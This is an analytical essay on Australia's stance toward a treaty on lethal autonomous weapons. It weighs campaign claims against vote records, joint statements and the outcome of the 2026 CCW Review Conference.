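The latest count supports the premise about the majority. On 4 September 2026 Automated Decision Research reported that 130 states, about two-thirds of the world's total, had expressed general support for a treaty since its monitoring began. Automated Decision Research is the campaign's own research team, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Research and monitoring*, but it publishes its assessment of each state, so others can check the total.

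Support has hardly grown lately. *The Political Landscape* (2025), a guide to national positions, gave the same team's figures for April 2025: 129 states in favour, 12 against and 54 undecided.

The team counts what governments have said, not what they have signed or promised to sign. "General support" can cover a government that wants negotiations at once and one that would merely welcome a treaty some day. The count also gives every state equal weight, however active it is in the talks. Of the 26 countries that spoke five times or more at the Geneva session of March 2026, 13 supported a treaty, eight did not and five had not declared a position. Opponents made up almost a third of this group, compared with 6 per cent of all states in the 2025 figures. Only five countries spoke more often than Australia.

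Dividing states into supporters and opponents also oversimplifies their positions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) found that governments weigh nuanced considerations but rarely voice them in the multilateral debate, which can then falsely appear to be a choice between negotiating a treaty and not negotiating one. SafeGround is still right that Australia is outside the majority, but the states outside it do not all hold the same view.

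### The government's case

Australia first argues that international humanitarian law applies to every weapon, including those not yet invented. An attack on civilians is illegal whether a soldier or a sensor picks the target. In March 2023, Australia and six partners submitted draft articles that apply this principle to autonomous weapons. They reflect the view that a lethal autonomous weapon can be lawful, as long as it is not designed to attack civilians or to operate without meaningful human involvement.

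The campaign objects to the content of such rules as well as their legal form. It wants to ban all autonomous weapons that target people, including enemy soldiers. Existing law allows armies to attack enemy soldiers, so clarifying that law could not produce such a ban. SafeGround objects partly on moral grounds, because it does not want machines to make life-and-death decisions even when the result would be lawful.

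Some experts doubt that stricter rules on human control would help. Deane-Peter Baker, an ethicist at the University of New South Wales, told Powell that keeping a "human in the loop" requires a reliable communications link, and that an army with such a link might as well use a remotely piloted weapon. This is a good objection to a rule that a person must approve every strike, but it has less force against SafeGround's proposal, because an operator can set limits before launch on where and for how long a weapon runs.

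To enforce the law, the Australian government relies on each state to review a new weapon's legality before using it. In April 2024, the Australian Defence Force convened an expert meeting in Sydney on how to do this for autonomous weapons, with participants from eight states. It followed a first meeting in March 2023. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2024), in *Weapons*, reproduces part of the report from the Sydney meeting.

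Reviews can stop an unlawful weapon before anyone is harmed, without waiting for a treaty. Their weakness is that each government judges its own weapons by its own reading of the law. Byrne adds that the "System of Control", the Australian military's framework for managing weapons, does not address human control in their design and use. A treaty would give reviewers in different countries a common standard, although each government would probably still have to check its own weapons against it.

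The rest of the government's case concerns the forum. On 12 May 2025, at the consultations in New York, Australia read a joint statement for 21 states, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and Canada. The Australian Mission to the United Nations published the text. The 21 states called the Group of Governmental Experts the "best chance" of an outcome that all states could accept. They said it had the necessary military, technical and legal expertise, and was open to observers from states outside the CCW. They also said a process elsewhere "would take us backwards rather than forwards". Many of them had expressed the same view in their submissions to the Secretary-General's 2024 report.

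SafeGround answered in its booklet that "no decisive progress can be made in the CCW". The CCW's record since then gives each side some support. Its annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will. In a working paper for that meeting, Australia (2025) demanded an end to "obstructionist tactics" but said it remained convinced that the CCW was equipped to deal with new weapons technologies. Ten months later the Group agreed by consensus on elements for an instrument, with Russia and the United States taking part. The elements are not a treaty, but SafeGround had underestimated what the forum could produce.

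### The landmine and cluster munition treaties

In 2024 Human Rights Watch compared Australia's position on autonomous weapons with its support for earlier weapons bans. Australia had helped bring about the treaties banning antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions, and still puts money and diplomatic effort into making them work. For autonomous weapons, it preferred voluntary measures such as a political declaration that the United States launched in 2023. Human Rights Watch blamed a "narrow national security approach", which it said had also kept Australia out of the negotiations on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

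States negotiated the landmine and cluster munition treaties outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Even so, Australia's ambassador, Clare Walsh, told the First Committee in October 2025 that both had "helped save countless lives", according to the Australian Mission to the United Nations' *United Nations General Assembly* (2025). By Australia's own account, a treaty can therefore do much good even if some states don't join it and it is negotiated outside the CCW.

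In the same speech, Ambassador Walsh said that "not every problem needs a treaty" and recommended political declarations and norms of responsible behaviour as well. Walsh did not mention autonomous weapons, so the remark shows a general preference rather than a policy on them.

There are also reasons to treat autonomous weapons differently from landmines and cluster munitions. Those weapons had been killing civilians for decades when states banned them, and it was fairly clear which objects a ban would cover. A ban on autonomous weapons is harder to define because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon. Campaigners can reply that governments will find it harder to give up autonomous weapons once their armed forces depend on them.

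### Australia and four other states

New Zealand and Kiribati are the campaign's most useful comparisons in Australia's region, while the United Kingdom and the United States are Australia's AUKUS partners.

| State | Sponsored the 2025 resolution | Joined the May 2025 statement | Joined the September 2025 call for negotiations | Position on a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | No | Yes | No | Opposed, by Powell's and Byrne's accounts |
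| New Zealand | Yes | No | Yes | Wants to negotiate binding rules |
| Kiribati | Yes | No | Yes, as an observer | Supports negotiations, by SafeGround's account |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | No | Opposed, by Byrne's account |
| United States | No | No | No | Opposed |

Australia's record matches the United Kingdom's in every column. The contrast with Kiribati is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kiribati has no armed forces and would give up little under a treaty. Australia is spending A$1.7 billion on the Ghost Shark underwater drone and more than A$2 billion on the Ghost Bat aircraft, according to Powell. New Zealand is a closer comparison because it is a Western ally of Australia with its own armed forces, but it is not in AUKUS.

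A yes vote on the resolutions is weak evidence of support for a treaty. The United States voted for them in 2023 and 2024 while still opposing treaty talks. In 2025 its representative spoke against the draft, so it almost certainly cast one of the five votes against it in committee, but neither that vote nor its 2026 vote is confirmed.

In the 2025 plenary, 164 states voted for the resolution, but nine months later the campaign counted only 130 that had ever supported a treaty. The campaign's count therefore left out at least 34 of the states that voted yes.

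A yes vote in 2025 means slightly more than one in the earlier years, because the 2025 text referred to "future negotiations" and the United States objected to the paragraph containing that phrase. If Australia voted yes, as Byrne reports, it accepted a text that its closest ally opposed. But the phrase did not commit Australia to a treaty, and the United States may have changed its position as much because a new administration took office that January as because of the text.

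### The call for negotiations in September 2025

At the Geneva talks in September 2025, Brazil spoke for 39 CCW parties and three observer states about the "rolling text", the chair's working draft of the elements, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. According to Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), the 42 states considered the text unfinished but a "sufficient basis for negotiations", and were ready to begin negotiating within the CCW. New Zealand and Nauru joined the statement as parties, and Kiribati and Samoa as observers. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States did not join.

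Nine of the 21 states for which Australia had spoken in May supported the call for the CCW to start negotiating: Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal and Sweden. They evidently saw no conflict between this and defending the CCW. France and Germany also have large arms industries, so the supporters included states with a lot at stake.

The 42 states' call was compatible with the two conditions in the joint explanation of vote that Australia supported that November. The negotiations would take place within the CCW, and the states asked for "an instrument" without specifying a treaty. Bulgaria, Finland and Sweden joined both the call and the explanation of vote.

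Australia's absence is therefore better evidence of its position than any of its yes votes, and it is the strongest support for Byrne's criticism. It does not prove that Australia opposes negotiations in principle. Australia's reasons are unconfirmed, but it may have wanted to use the year the Group still had to finish its work, or to change parts of the rolling text first.

The supporters repeated the call in a working paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted for the CCW's November meeting on behalf of 44 states. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined, while Malawi and Samoa were no longer listed. Australia was again absent from the list. In its own paper for the meeting, Australia promised to do its utmost for "a successful GGE outcome" but did not mention negotiations.

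By September 2026 the number of states that had supported negotiating on the basis of the Geneva text had risen to 76, according to Automated Decision Research. Seventy of them were CCW parties, a majority of the convention's 128. Some of the 76 had not explicitly supported a treaty, so they are not all among the 130 states that had. It is unconfirmed whether Australia was one of the 30 states that joined after 2025.

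### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Group's mandate ended in 2026, and the CCW's parties had to decide at their November review conference what to do with the elements. Governments said what they wanted at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026). New Zealand's representative said it was "high time" to move from deliberation to negotiating a binding framework. Japan and South Korea, which had submitted the 2023 draft articles with Australia, wanted discussions to continue in the CCW. The United States wanted a new mandate that built on the Group's work.

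New Zealand then joined Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Panama in proposing that the conference launch negotiations. The proposal failed. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday, and left open whether it would be legally binding.

Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in a personal account of the talks for *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that the parties had avoided the word "negotiate" and had dropped a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence. The work will proceed by consensus.

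This outcome keeps the work in the CCW and leaves open what kind of instrument will result, so it meets both conditions in the joint explanation that Australia supported in 2025. That does not show that Australia argued for the weaker wording. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, and what Australia said at the conference is unconfirmed, including whether it supported the seven states' proposal.

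Rauf expects the states most committed to binding rules to consider negotiating outside the CCW if the next two years bring no meaningful result. He compared such a move to the Oslo Process, which produced the cluster munition treaty that Australia now praises. Australia would then have to choose between the CCW, which it has defended, and a negotiation of that kind.

Stop Killer Robots criticised the conference as a whole, calling its outcome a "watered-down mandate". SafeGround is not known to have judged Australia's part in it, so Byrne's article of February 2026 remains the campaign's latest known detailed assessment of the government.
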